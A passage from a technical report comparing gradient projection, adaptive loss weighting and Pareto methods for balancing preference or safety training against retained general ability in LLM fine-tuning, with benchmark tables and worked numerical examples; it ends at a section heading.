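The reference data are instruction answers rather than pretraining text, so in SFT the conflict is between one supervised loss and others. For DPO, Sun and colleagues also prepared rejected answers for the reference sets, which suggests that the reference gradients in DPO also come from a preference loss.

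The next two tables give scores without and with OGPSA. The first four benchmarks measure how often the model refuses or safely handles harmful requests. GPQA and MMLU test knowledge, IFEval tests instruction following, HHH tests helpfulness and honesty, and AdvGLUE tests robustness to misleading wording.

| Llama3.1-8B | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88.50 | 83.00 → 86.00 | 81.00 → 95.00 | 87.00 → 91.50 |
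| WildChat | 15.80 | 50.00 → 47.00 | 42.80 → 38.40 | 59.40 → 45.80 |
| Stereotype | 89.85 | 89.08 → 92.53 | 70.31 → 75.86 | 72.61 → 88.12 |
| StrongReject | 56.59 | 97.27 → 94.81 | 97.66 → 85.89 | 99.87 → 94.48 |
| SimpleQA | 1.90 | 0.72 → 2.88 | 0.25 → 3.05 | 0.28 → 3.28 |
| GPQA | 22.90 | 24.58 → 25.59 | 23.57 → 23.57 | 26.94 → 27.95 |
| MMLU | 71.07 | 70.00 → 70.93 | 66.21 → 71.57 | 69.00 → 70.00 |
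| IFEval | 67.28 | 57.12 → 60.26 | 41.22 → 63.77 | 43.25 → 57.67 |
| HHH | 86.61 | 87.89 → 89.18 | 77.92 → 83.71 | 84.53 → 84.98 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.30 | 41.92 → 43.59 | 33.17 → 49.59 | 34.51 → 43.73 |

| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 65.50 | 87.00 → 87.50 | 87.00 → 94.50 | 92.50 → 90.50 |
| WildChat | 16.00 | 64.20 → 57.60 | 41.40 → 49.40 | 65.80 → 63.60 |
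| Stereotype | 96.74 | 100.00 → 100.00 | 98.47 → 99.23 | 99.62 → 100.00 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 → 87.37 | 63.60 → 72.64 | 95.53 → 97.14 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 → 3.61 | 1.57 → 3.35 | 0.53 → 3.03 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 → 34.68 | 31.31 → 34.51 | 30.98 → 31.31 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 → 73.21 | 73.43 → 72.79 | 72.14 → 70.64 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 → 63.03 | 63.22 → 63.40 | 51.94 → 63.96 |
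| HHH | 88.77 | 88.34 → 89.97 | 87.52 → 90.68 | 88.36 → 88.98 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 → 69.72 | 74.60 → 74.05 | 66.92 → 72.35 |

OGPSA helped most clearly with Llama's instruction following after DPO. Plain training cut the score from 67.28 to 41.22, but with OGPSA it was 63.77. Small differences deserve less weight, because Sun and colleagues report two HHH scores for Qwen's SFT run with OGPSA at the standard settings, 89.97 in two tables and 87.07 in four others.

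The summary figure for OGPSA, "Avg. Gain", is misleading because it averages each benchmark's relative change from the original model, which gives more weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. For Llama, one point on SimpleQA counts as much as 37 points on MMLU. When Llama undergoes SFT, OGPSA raises Avg. Gain from 20.19 to 31.50, but almost all of that rise comes from SimpleQA moving from 0.72% to 2.88%, about two more correct answers per hundred questions.

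| Model and training | Rise in Avg. Gain | Part from SimpleQA | Part from the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 11.31 | 11.37 | −0.06 |
| Llama, DPO | 20.39 | 14.74 | 5.65 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 13.24 | 15.79 | −2.55 |
| Qwen, SFT | 5.15 | 8.47 | −3.32 |
| Qwen, DPO | 14.75 | 5.35 | 9.40 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 8.76 | 7.51 | 1.25 |

OGPSA still leads on plain averages, but by a smaller margin. Each cell in the next table gives the average of the four safety benchmarks, then the average of the other six. The middle column is the replay baseline, which mixed 10,000 UltraFeedback samples into the safety data.

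| Model and training | Safety data only | With 10,000 UltraFeedback samples | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 79.8 / 47.0 | 65.2 / 46.5 | 80.1 / 48.7 |
| Llama, DPO | 72.9 / 40.4 | 56.5 / 50.0 | 73.8 / 49.2 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 79.7 / 43.1 | 69.2 / 48.0 | 80.0 / 47.9 |
| Qwen, SFT | 85.4 / 53.7 | 68.4 / 52.0 | 83.1 / 55.7 |
| Qwen, DPO | 72.6 / 55.3 | 60.9 / 56.0 | 78.9 / 56.5 |
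| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 88.4 / 51.8 | 73.7 / 54.1 | 87.8 / 55.0 |

OGPSA raised the general average in all six cases, by 1.2 to 8.8 points, and noticeably lowered the safety average only for Qwen after SFT. Mixing in UltraFeedback recovered about as much general ability as OGPSA for Llama after DPO and after SFT followed by DPO, but it undid much of the safety training.

That baseline uses a single mixture of instruction data rather than pretraining text with a tuned weight. The SFT run used 3.97 million input tokens without UltraFeedback and 25.21 million with it, so about 84% of the tokens in the mixture came from UltraFeedback. A mixture with 1,000 general samples, or a lower weight on them, might have kept more of the safety training. Without such runs, OGPSA can't be compared with the trade-off curve for data mixing.

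Training took 1 hour 49 minutes with SFT, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with the mixture. OGPSA used 4.39 million tokens, only about 10% more than SFT, but its extra gradient computations and projections raised the training time by about 60%.

It is not obvious why removing two directions out of billions should help this much. Sun and colleagues argue that the reference data should match the abilities to be preserved. For Qwen after DPO, a single UltraFeedback direction left SimpleQA at 1.94%, while a single HaluEval direction brought it to 3.17%. But in the SFT setting, replacing both reference sets with 200 grade-school mathematics problems also restored SimpleQA, to 3.44%. That result would fit a simpler explanation. The model learns to refuse from the safety data, and the gradient of almost any ordinary answer opposes a general tendency to refuse, so projection may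 mainly stop refusals from spreading to harmless questions.

### Projection within each module

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, apply PCGrad separately to each module, such as one layer's attention block. Both of their objectives are rewards, one for correct answers to mathematics problems and one for chat responses, which a reward model trained on preferences scores. They argue that projecting over the whole model is too cautious, because a conflict in one module then alters the gradient in modules where the two tasks agree.

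Modular surgery raised the average over 11 benchmarks by 4.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with standard multi-task reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of the two tasks.

| Model | Plain mixing | PCGrad on the whole model | PCGrad per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |

Ordinary PCGrad produced nearly all of the gain, and splitting the model into modules added only 0.1 and 0.7 points. The split helped more when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third task for Llama. Plain mixing then averaged 27.3, whole-model projection 30.3 and modular projection 32.6.

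With two tasks, most of the gain is in chat. Qwen's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.2 to 59.3, which accounts for about 3.0 of the 4.5 points gained. Its mathematics average rose from 58.9 to 60.0, while Llama's fell slightly, from 34.1 to 33.5. Since PCGrad gives more weight to the shorter gradient, a fixed weight that favored chat might have produced a similar shift.

Cai and colleagues did not tune such a weight. They tried plain mixing on Qwen with mathematics and chat data in ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1, and found that even training on 90% mathematics data did not match training on mathematics alone. Their main comparison uses only the 1:1 mixture.

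### Reinforcement learning and self-distillation

*CORD* (October 2026) combines GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra hints about the task. The conflict ratio was 48.2%, no higher than chance, but projecting the distillation gradient whenever it conflicted with the RL gradient still improved results in the training experiments. These experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and three existing training recipes in two simulated environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and WebShop (online shopping).

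| Recipe | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 71.3 | 59.2 |
| Skill-SD, without → with projection | 76.4 → 77.9 | 55.8 → 59.4 |
| GRPO+OPSD, without → with projection | 65.0 → 80.9 | 64.8 → 64.5 |
| SDAR, without → with projection | 73.8 → 77.7 | 60.7 → 64.6 |

Each result comes from one training run evaluated four times. The significance tests account for variation between evaluations but not between training runs. Two of the five gains, GRPO+OPSD on ALFWorld and Skill-SD on WebShop, remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

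The largest gain, 15.9 points, is the hardest to explain. In this implementation of GRPO+OPSD, the gradient of the distillation term does not depend on the teacher. It only raises the probability of tokens the model has just generated, and such gradients average to about zero over many samples. Removing a small part of such an uninformative term should not change success this much, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the gain.

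A comparison of projection rules on WebShop, using the Skill-SD loss, shows how much the results depend on the distillation weight λ:

| Rule | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 55.75 | 56.75 |
| Protect RL, under conflict only | 59.35 | 61.85 |
| Protect RL, always | 62.65 | 61.25 |
| Protect distillation, under conflict only | 58.35 | 61.90 |
| Protect distillation, always | 38.90 | 62.10 |
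| PCGrad | 63.10 | 58.85 |

Protecting distillation at every step worked very badly at the lower weight. This rule removes the same part of the RL gradient however small λ is, so even a loss with a tiny weight can block a large part of the other objective's update. The same would be true if a developer protected the pretraining gradient but gave it a small γ.

These runs also suggest how much training results can vary. With RL protected under conflict and λ = 0.005, the models in the table reached 61.85% success, but another set with the same listed settings reached 55.55%. This 6.3-point difference is larger than every WebShop gain in the main comparison.

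The experiments tested too few fixed weights to show how well a tuned one would compete with projection. The main comparison keeps each recipe's original coefficient, and the test above adds only one more value. At both values, plain addition did worse than GRPO alone, which is equivalent to λ = 0, so the best fixed weight for this recipe may be lower than either. Projection also takes longer because it needs the two gradients separately. The researchers measured 1.78 times the usual time for each model update and estimated 1.2 times for a whole training iteration, which also includes generating the agent's actions.

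Batch size also changed the ranking when training continued from one partly trained ALFWorld model with batches of 32, 64 or 128 responses. At 32, protecting RL gave 57.5% success and plain addition gave 52.5%. At 128, plain addition reached 61.8%, compared with 58.1% when RL was protected and 55.9% when distillation was protected. Larger batches give less noisy gradients but also mean fewer updates for the same amount of data, and this test doesn't separate the two effects.

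## Adjusting the weights during training

Projection changes the weights on the two gradients as a by-product. A developer can also change them directly by replacing the fixed mixing weight γ with one that a rule recomputes during training. The rule may use signals such as the length of each gradient, how fast each loss is falling, or the current level of each loss, which one method uses as a measure of uncertainty. To combine supervised and reinforcement learning, Lv and colleagues choose between the two based on the model's success rate on each problem, while *GAC* (2026) calculates the supervised weight from the noise in the two gradients and a measure of their disagreement.

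Most of these signals don't depend on the angle between the gradients, although weights that solve a minimum-norm problem do. Adaptive weights therefore mainly correct imbalance, where one objective dominates the update, which can happen even when the gradients don't conflict.

### Scaling both gradients to the same length

The simplest rule scales both descent directions to length 1 before adding them. In the example pair, d_pref = (1, 0) already has length 1, and d_LM = (−1, 2) becomes about (−0.45, 0.89). The scaled directions add to about (0.55, 0.89). A step of size 0.01 along this sum lowers the preference loss by about 0.006 and the language modeling loss by about 0.012, while a step along the unscaled sum leaves the preference loss unchanged. A fixed γ of 0.45 would give the same update.

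With two objectives, scaling each gradient to unit length before adding them reduces both losses to first order unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the sum's dot product with each unit gradient is 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The scaling also removes the effect of units. If a developer multiplies the rewards and β by ten, the preference gradient becomes ten times as long, but the scaled update stays the same.

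However, giving the gradients equal length does not make them equally important. A pretrained model's language modeling gradient is short because the loss is near its minimum. Scaling that gradient up also scales up its noise. If the true gradient makes up 1% of a batch gradient's squared length, it still makes up 1% after scaling, but the noise in the other 99% now has a much larger influence on the update.

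The rule also prevents the developer from choosing the trade-off. With a fixed γ, the language modeling gradient grows as the model moves away from its pretrained state, until it balances the preference gradient. Scaling removes this growth, and two opposed directions of length 1 cancel anywhere on the Pareto front, so training can stop at any trade-off, as with PCGrad. Shortening the language modeling direction to 0.5 does not restore the choice, because the two directions can then never cancel, and each small step lowers the preference loss regardless of its effect on language modeling.

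### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, combined gradient length with the rate of learning. Their method trains a network on the weighted sum of the losses, Σ wᵢLᵢ, and updates the weights at every step:

1. Measure Gᵢ, the length of the gradient of wᵢLᵢ, usually only in the last layer that the tasks share, to save computation.
2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training, then divide this ratio by the average ratio over all tasks. The result, rᵢ, is above 1 for a task that is learning more slowly than average.
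3. Set a target length for each gradient, Ḡ · rᵢ^α, where Ḡ is the average of the Gᵢ.
4. Take a gradient step on the weights to reduce Σ |Gᵢ − Ḡ · rᵢ^α|, treating the targets as constants.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

Setting α = 0 aims for equal lengths. A larger α gives slow tasks longer gradients.

This definition of slow learning works poorly for preference training. A pretrained model's language modeling loss has little room to fall, so its ratio stays near 1 while the preference loss drops. GradNorm would treat language modeling as the slow task and keep raising its weight. Once the two gradients opposed each other, the update would push the model back towards its starting point. The ratio also assumes positive losses, but a loss defined as the negative of an expected reward can be zero or negative.

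### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derived weights from a model of the errors. If a task's errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², its negative log-likelihood is L/(2σ²) + log σ, up to a constant, where L is the squared error. For two such tasks, training minimizes

L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

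over the network's parameters and over σ₁ and σ₂. A noisy task gets a large σ and therefore a small weight, while the logarithms keep σ from growing without limit. For classification, an approximation gives L/σ² + log σ. In practice the network learns log σ², which avoids division by zero.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = L for the squared error and σ² = 2L for classification. In both cases the weight on the loss is 1/(2L). Once σ reaches its optimal value for the current loss, the method therefore minimizes half the sum of the logarithms of the losses, and the weight on each loss increases as that loss falls.

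GradNorm with a positive α does the opposite. Suppose the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.35 and the pretraining loss has risen from 2.50 to 2.60, and the preference gradient is now twice as long as the language modeling gradient. At their targets, the rules would set these values of γ:

| Rule | Effective γ |
|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 2.0 |
| GradNorm with α = 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.13 |

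The largest value is about 44 times the smallest, although all three rules are applied to the same model at the same moment. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) attributes the difference to the methods' purposes, since GradNorm balances the pace of learning across tasks and ignores task uncertainty. The developer wants to gain reward without losing too much general ability, and neither GradNorm nor uncertainty weighting is designed for that. In language modeling, the uncertainty also comes largely from the text itself. Even a perfect model has a substantial loss because nobody can predict every next word, and uncertainty weighting reduces the weight accordingly. Kendall and colleagues themselves ask whether an optimal weighting exists without a single higher-level goal.

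### How adaptive weights compare with fixed ones on images

Both methods come from computer vision, and both papers include a comparison with good fixed weights. Kendall and colleagues trained a network on street scenes to label every pixel, separate individual objects and estimate depth. Pixel labeling scored 50.1% with equal weights, 62.8% with approximately optimal fixed weights from a grid search, and 63.4% with uncertainty weighting. Tuning the fixed weights therefore accounted for 12.7 of the 13.3 points gained on pixel labeling, and about 60% of the improvement on the other two tasks.

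Chen and colleagues tested adaptation more directly. They trained a network with GradNorm on indoor scenes, averaged each weight over the run, and trained a new network with the weights fixed at those averages. Across three experiments with three tasks each, the adaptive network had the lower error in five of the nine cases and the fixed one in four. The adaptive network had the lower error on all three tasks with one architecture, so changing the weights during training may sometimes help. But much of GradNorm's advantage over equal weights came from finding good values, which a developer can also find by searching for constant weights.

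### Whether longer gradients mean larger gains

Gradient length would be a better basis for setting weights if it indicated how much each objective could still improve. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this for mixtures of reinforcement learning tasks in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. One mixture contained programming, competition mathematics (MATH), questions about financial reports (FinQA) and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Another contained simple arithmetic and two sets of harder mathematics problems.

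Noise lengthens a batch gradient. To keep it out of the measurements, they split each batch in half and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients, where the noise cancels out on average. They measured only the last attention block, after checking in one model that earlier blocks gave a similar ranking of tasks.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient for programming was up to about 4 times as long as that for MATH (15 times in squared length), and the gradient for arithmetic was up to about 6 times as long as those for the other mathematics tasks (33 times in squared length). The longer gradients did not bring larger gains in reward. Programming was among the least improved of the four tasks in its mixture, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Reward, advantage, prompt length and response length also did not explain the differences in gradient length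 between tasks.

Wu and colleagues also sampled tasks more often when their gradients were longer, while giving every task at least a 10% chance of being sampled. If gradient length indicated potential gains, this should have raised average accuracy.

| Model | Four domains, equal sampling → by gradient length | Mathematics, equal sampling → by gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 → 50.5 | 63.3 → 64.2 |
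| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 → 46.1 | 55.6 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 → 60.5 | 69.7 → 66.0 |

The average fell in five of six cases. Curvature can explain why gradient length is a poor guide to how far the loss can still fall when comparing different tasks. Take the losses 50x² and ½y², at x = 0.1 and y = 1. Each can still fall by 0.5, but their gradients have lengths of 10 and 1. Within one task, the curvature stays roughly the same, so gains do tend to shrink as the gradient shrinks.

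These results count against giving longer gradients more weight, but they don't show that equal lengths work better, because none of the runs scaled the gradients. They do suggest that developers should not treat the length of a pretraining gradient as a sign of its importance.

### Alternating between DPO and supervised training

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) combined DPO on human comparisons of chatbot answers with SFT on instructions answered by GPT-4. This pair is closer to this report's subject, although the SFT loss is a language modeling loss on answers rather than on pretraining text.

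They judge a model by how far its combined loss, λL_DPO + (1 − λ)L_SFT, lies above the lowest possible value. This is the familiar weighted sum, with γ = (1 − λ)/λ. Their first theorem shows that when T steps of DPO are followed by T steps of SFT, datasets exist for which the expected gap stays above a positive constant however large T becomes, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. The SFT phase has no term for the preference loss, so longer training does not recover what DPO achieved. The proof covers a model whose logits are linear in the trained parameters, as when training changes only the last layer. The datasets in the proof do not give contradictory answers to the same input, but the theorem does not establish how often real datasets behave this way.

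Their first remedy, ALRIGHT, takes a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise. The average update is λ times the DPO gradient plus 1 − λ times the SFT gradient, the same as for a fixed weighted sum of the two objectives. In the same simplified setting, a second theorem shows that the gap shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T, up to a constant. With an optimizer such as Adam, the match with a weighted sum is only approximate, because the optimizer rescales each step. ALRIGHT does not respond to the state of training, so any advantage over sequential training is evidence for mixing the objectives, not for adapting the weights.

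MAXRIGHT adapts during training by comparing λ(L_DPO − L*_DPO) with (1 − λ)(L_SFT − L*_SFT) and updating the model on the objective with the larger value. L* is the lowest loss that training on one objective alone can reach. To save time, the version in the main experiments evaluates both losses only every tenth step and otherwise uses the most recent value of each. With Pythia-1B, a small open model, evaluating both losses at every step kept the model close to the intended trade-off but took longer, while evaluating them every 1,000 steps made it swing back and forth between the objectives.

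Fernando and colleagues also trained on the weighted sum, which they call Mix. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA adapters, then measured its MMLU score and how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred its answers to the chosen ones in the preference dataset. The three numbers in each cell are for λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and they divided the epochs of sequential training in the same proportions.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
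|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

Mix raised the average win rate from 60.7% to 84.8%, so a fixed weight accounts for most of the improvement over sequential training. ALRIGHT averaged 87.1% and MAXRIGHT 85.5%. On MMLU, Mix averaged 73.0%, ALRIGHT 74.3% and MAXRIGHT 73.3%. MAXRIGHT, the adaptive method, was thus slightly ahead of Mix on both tests but behind ALRIGHT, which alternates at random. ALRIGHT's MMLU score fell by two points and then rose by almost three as λ increased, which suggests that differences this small are mostly noise.

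The win rates are also hard to interpret as a measure of forgetting. For Llama, sequential training ran SFT first and DPO last, so no later stage could have made the model forget its preference training, yet it had by far the lowest win rates. The judge may have favored the long, orderly style of the GPT-4 answers used for SFT. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model began "Lures for fish. And stuff", while the jointly trained models gave fuller lists.

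On Pythia-1B, ALRIGHT's final models were spread along the trade-off curve about as widely as Mix's. At every λ tested, MAXRIGHT came closest to the ideal point, where both losses equal their separate minimums. Comparing distances at the same λ favors MAXRIGHT somewhat, though. When MAXRIGHT's rule reaches a balance, λ sets the ratio between the two losses' gaps from their minimums, whereas in Mix it sets the relative weight of the two gradients. The same λ can therefore lead the two methods to different points on the same curve, and a more balanced point will often be closer to the ideal one, so a fair test would compare the whole curves.

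The alternating methods' clearest advantage over Mix was training time. Compared with sequential training, Mix took up to 53% longer on Pythia and up to 58% longer on Llama, while the alternating methods added little time. Mix takes longer partly because it processes more data, with each step using a batch from both datasets. MAXRIGHT needs two preliminary training runs to estimate the minimum losses, although a developer can reuse the estimates for other values of λ.

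Fernando and colleagues argue that Mix needs much more memory because it must handle both losses at once. They report that GPU utilization was up to 37% higher for Mix on Pythia and 7% higher on Llama, but utilization normally measures how busy a processor is, not how much memory it uses. A developer can avoid most of the extra memory use by computing and storing one gradient before starting the other, as OpenAI did in PPO-ptx.

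### Changing the supervised weight during reinforcement learning

Several recent methods vary the weight on a supervised loss while a model learns from checkable rewards. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared a changing weight with several constants. Their method, CHORD, minimizes (1 − μ)L_GRPO + μL_SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions as the supervised data, and lowered μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. This schedule reached a higher reward than constant values such as 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The smallest constant did less harm than the larger ones but did not significantly improve on reinforcement learning alone.

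The researchers suggest that a constant weight makes the model keep fitting two styles of answer. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, while the original model's averaged 659. A falling weight lets the model learn from DeepSeek-R1's solutions early and then develop its own approach.

CHORD's schedule is fixed in advance, so its results show a benefit from changing the weight, but not from adjusting it in response to gradients or losses. A second version of CHORD did about as well or better with μ constant at 0.1. This version multiplies the loss on each token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that token. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so tokens with very low or very high probability have little effect.

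| Test (%) | RL alone | Falling μ | Constant μ with token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | 52.1 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.2 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.5 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) | 45.8 | 43.3 | 56.2 |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 77.1 | 77.6 | 78.5 |

The MMLU-Pro row is the most relevant to the alignment tax. In that row, the falling weight scored below reinforcement learning alone, while the constant weight with token weighting scored about 10 points above it. The parts of the supervised data the model learned from seem to have mattered more than how μ changed over time.

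Zhang and colleagues also tried a weight that falls as the average reward rises, μ = max(0, τ − average reward). The model scored 78.1% on the tool-use test with τ = 0.5 and 75.6% with τ = 0.7, so the developer still has to tune τ.

Decreasing the weight on a pretraining loss during training would probably be a mistake. A decreasing weight can suit worked solutions, which can be phased out once the model has learned from them. Pretraining text helps the model retain what it already knows, and the risk of losing that knowledge grows as preference training moves the parameters further. When Song and colleagues stopped adding general text halfway through reinforcement learning, the held-out loss rose again.

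*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the supervised weight to 0.5 · exp(−H), where H is the model's entropy, which is high when its next-token probabilities are spread out. The model therefore learns less from demonstrations when it is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this averaged 59.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 55.1% with a constant weight of 1. But the adaptive weight never exceeds 0.5, so the four-point gain could come entirely from using a lower weight. A run with the weight held at its average, like the one Chen and colleagues made for GradNorm, would have tested whether adapting the weight helped.

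## Pareto methods and the limits of a weighted sum

People use the name "Pareto method" for two tasks. One is to find an update that improves every objective from the model's current position. The other is to trace the whole Pareto front so that a developer can choose among the available trade-offs. A method can succeed at the first task and be no help with the second, because a model that improves on both objectives at every step may still reach the front at a point that nobody chose.

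### The shortest average of two gradients

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) looks for a common improvement. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to deep networks. At each step, MGDA averages the descent directions, α d_pref + (1 − α) d_LM with α between 0 and 1, and uses the α that makes the average shortest. If we draw the two directions as arrows from the origin, the possible averages form the straight segment between their tips, and MGDA takes the point on it nearest the origin. Setting the derivative of the squared length to zero gives

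α = ⟨d_LM − d_pref, d_LM⟩ / ‖d_LM − d_pref‖²

If the result lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearest point is an end of the segment, and MGDA uses the shorter gradient alone.

In the example pair, d_pref = (1, 0) and d_LM = (−1, 2), so α = 6/8 = 0.75. The update is 0.75 (1, 0) + 0.25 (−1, 2) = (0.5, 0.5), and a step of size 0.01 lowers both losses by 0.005. The losses fall equally because the update, as the nearest point to the origin, is perpendicular to the segment between the two directions and so has the same dot product with both.

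Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that this holds for any number of objectives with weights strictly between 0 and 1. They consider it a drawback because an objective already near its optimum limits progress on the others.

A pretrained model is an extreme case. Suppose the preference gradient has length 1, the language modeling gradient has length 0.02, and the two are perpendicular. MGDA gives the preference gradient a weight of only 0.0004, so the preference loss falls about 2,500 times more slowly than it would along d_pref alone. A higher learning rate would not fix this, because the update points almost entirely along d_LM. In the three-token example, d_LM starts at exactly zero, so the shortest weighted average of the two gradients is also zero and preference training never begins.

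MGDA stops wherever some weighted average of the two gradients is zero, a condition called *Pareto stationarity*. Every smooth interior point on the front satisfies this condition, including the starting point of a perfectly pretrained model. Where training ends depends on the starting parameters, the learning rate and the noise, and the developer can't choose the endpoint by setting a weight.

### CAGrad and Nash-MTL

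Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), the method that *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* proposes, keeps the update close to the average direction d₀. It solves

maximize min(⟨d, d_pref⟩, ⟨d, d_LM⟩) subject to ‖d − d₀‖ ≤ c‖d₀‖

CAGrad searches within a limited distance of the average gradient for the update that most helps whichever objective gains least. Setting c = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent on the average loss. For the example pair, d₀ = (0, 1), and with c = 0.5 the update is (0.5, 1).

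When c is below 1, the update cannot shrink to zero unless d₀ does, so CAGrad can settle only where the gradient of the average loss is zero. A developer can control the trade-off by replacing the average with a weighted average, but CAGrad then has the same possible stopping points as ordinary training on that weighted sum. It may still follow a different path during training, which can lead it to a different minimum when the loss has several.

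*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) describes Nash-MTL as a bargaining game between tasks. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains. With two objectives and a step of fixed length, that product is largest when the step bisects the angle between the gradients. The equal-length rule gives the same direction, so for two objectives Nash-MTL can also stop anywhere on the Pareto front.

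| Rule | Update, up to length | Equivalent fixed γ | Change in preference loss | Change in language modeling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | −0.005 | −0.015 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.55, 0.89) | 0.45 | −0.006 | −0.012 |

Like projection, each rule is equivalent to choosing γ for a single step. Any advantage over a fixed weight must therefore come from changing γ during training or from reaching trade-offs that no fixed weight reaches.

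### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Suppose a developer can produce three models, P, Q and R, and measures how far each of their losses lies above the best attainable value:

| Model | Preference loss | Language modeling loss | Sum with weights of ½ | Larger of the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models are Pareto optimal, since none is at least as good as another on both losses. Yet no weighted sum selects Q. If the preference loss has weight w and the other loss has weight 1 − w, then P, Q and R score 1 − w, 0.6 and w. Either P or R always scores 0.5 or less, which is lower than Q's score.

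On a graph with preference loss on the horizontal axis and language modeling loss on the vertical, P is at the top left, R is at the bottom right, and Q is above the straight line between them. Minimizing a weighted sum is like sliding a tilted ruler in from the lower left until it touches a model. Whatever the tilt, the ruler touches P or R before Q. On a continuous front, the ruler likewise misses any section that bulges away from the lower left, so gradually raising γ makes the result jump from one end of the bulge to the other.

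*Tchebycheff scalarization* minimizes the largest value of λᵢ(Lᵢ − zᵢ) instead of a weighted sum, where λᵢ is the weight on objective i and zᵢ is a value at or just below the lowest loss that objective can reach. With equal weights, it selects Q in the table. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates a classical theorem that a solution is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no other solution improves every objective, if and only if it minimizes this maximum for some choice of weights.

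The maximum is hard to train on because its gradient jumps whenever a different objective becomes the largest. MAXRIGHT, which trains on the objective with the larger weighted gap, follows essentially this rule. For smooth convex objectives, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with the maximum, compared with 1/ε for a smooth function. Lin, Zhang and colleagues therefore minimize

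μ log Σ exp(λᵢ(Lᵢ − zᵢ)/μ)

which approaches the maximum as μ shrinks. Its gradient is a weighted sum that favors the objective with the larger gap. With equal λᵢ of ½ and μ = 0.1, gaps of 0.4 for preferences and 0.1 for language modeling give an effective γ of 0.22. If the language modeling gap grew to 0.4, γ would rise to 1. The pretrained model's own loss would be a natural zᵢ for language modeling, but the best attainable reward is harder to know in advance.

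Missing Q may matter little in practice. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer can serve one of two models at random for each input, which makes the expected losses an average of the two models' losses. Choosing P or R with equal probability gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each objective, better than Q on both. For any point inside such a bulge, some mixture has lower expected losses. The mixture is a poor substitute only if users need every answer to be a compromise, because for each objective, half the answers would come from the model that is bad at it.

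### When a weighted sum covers the whole front

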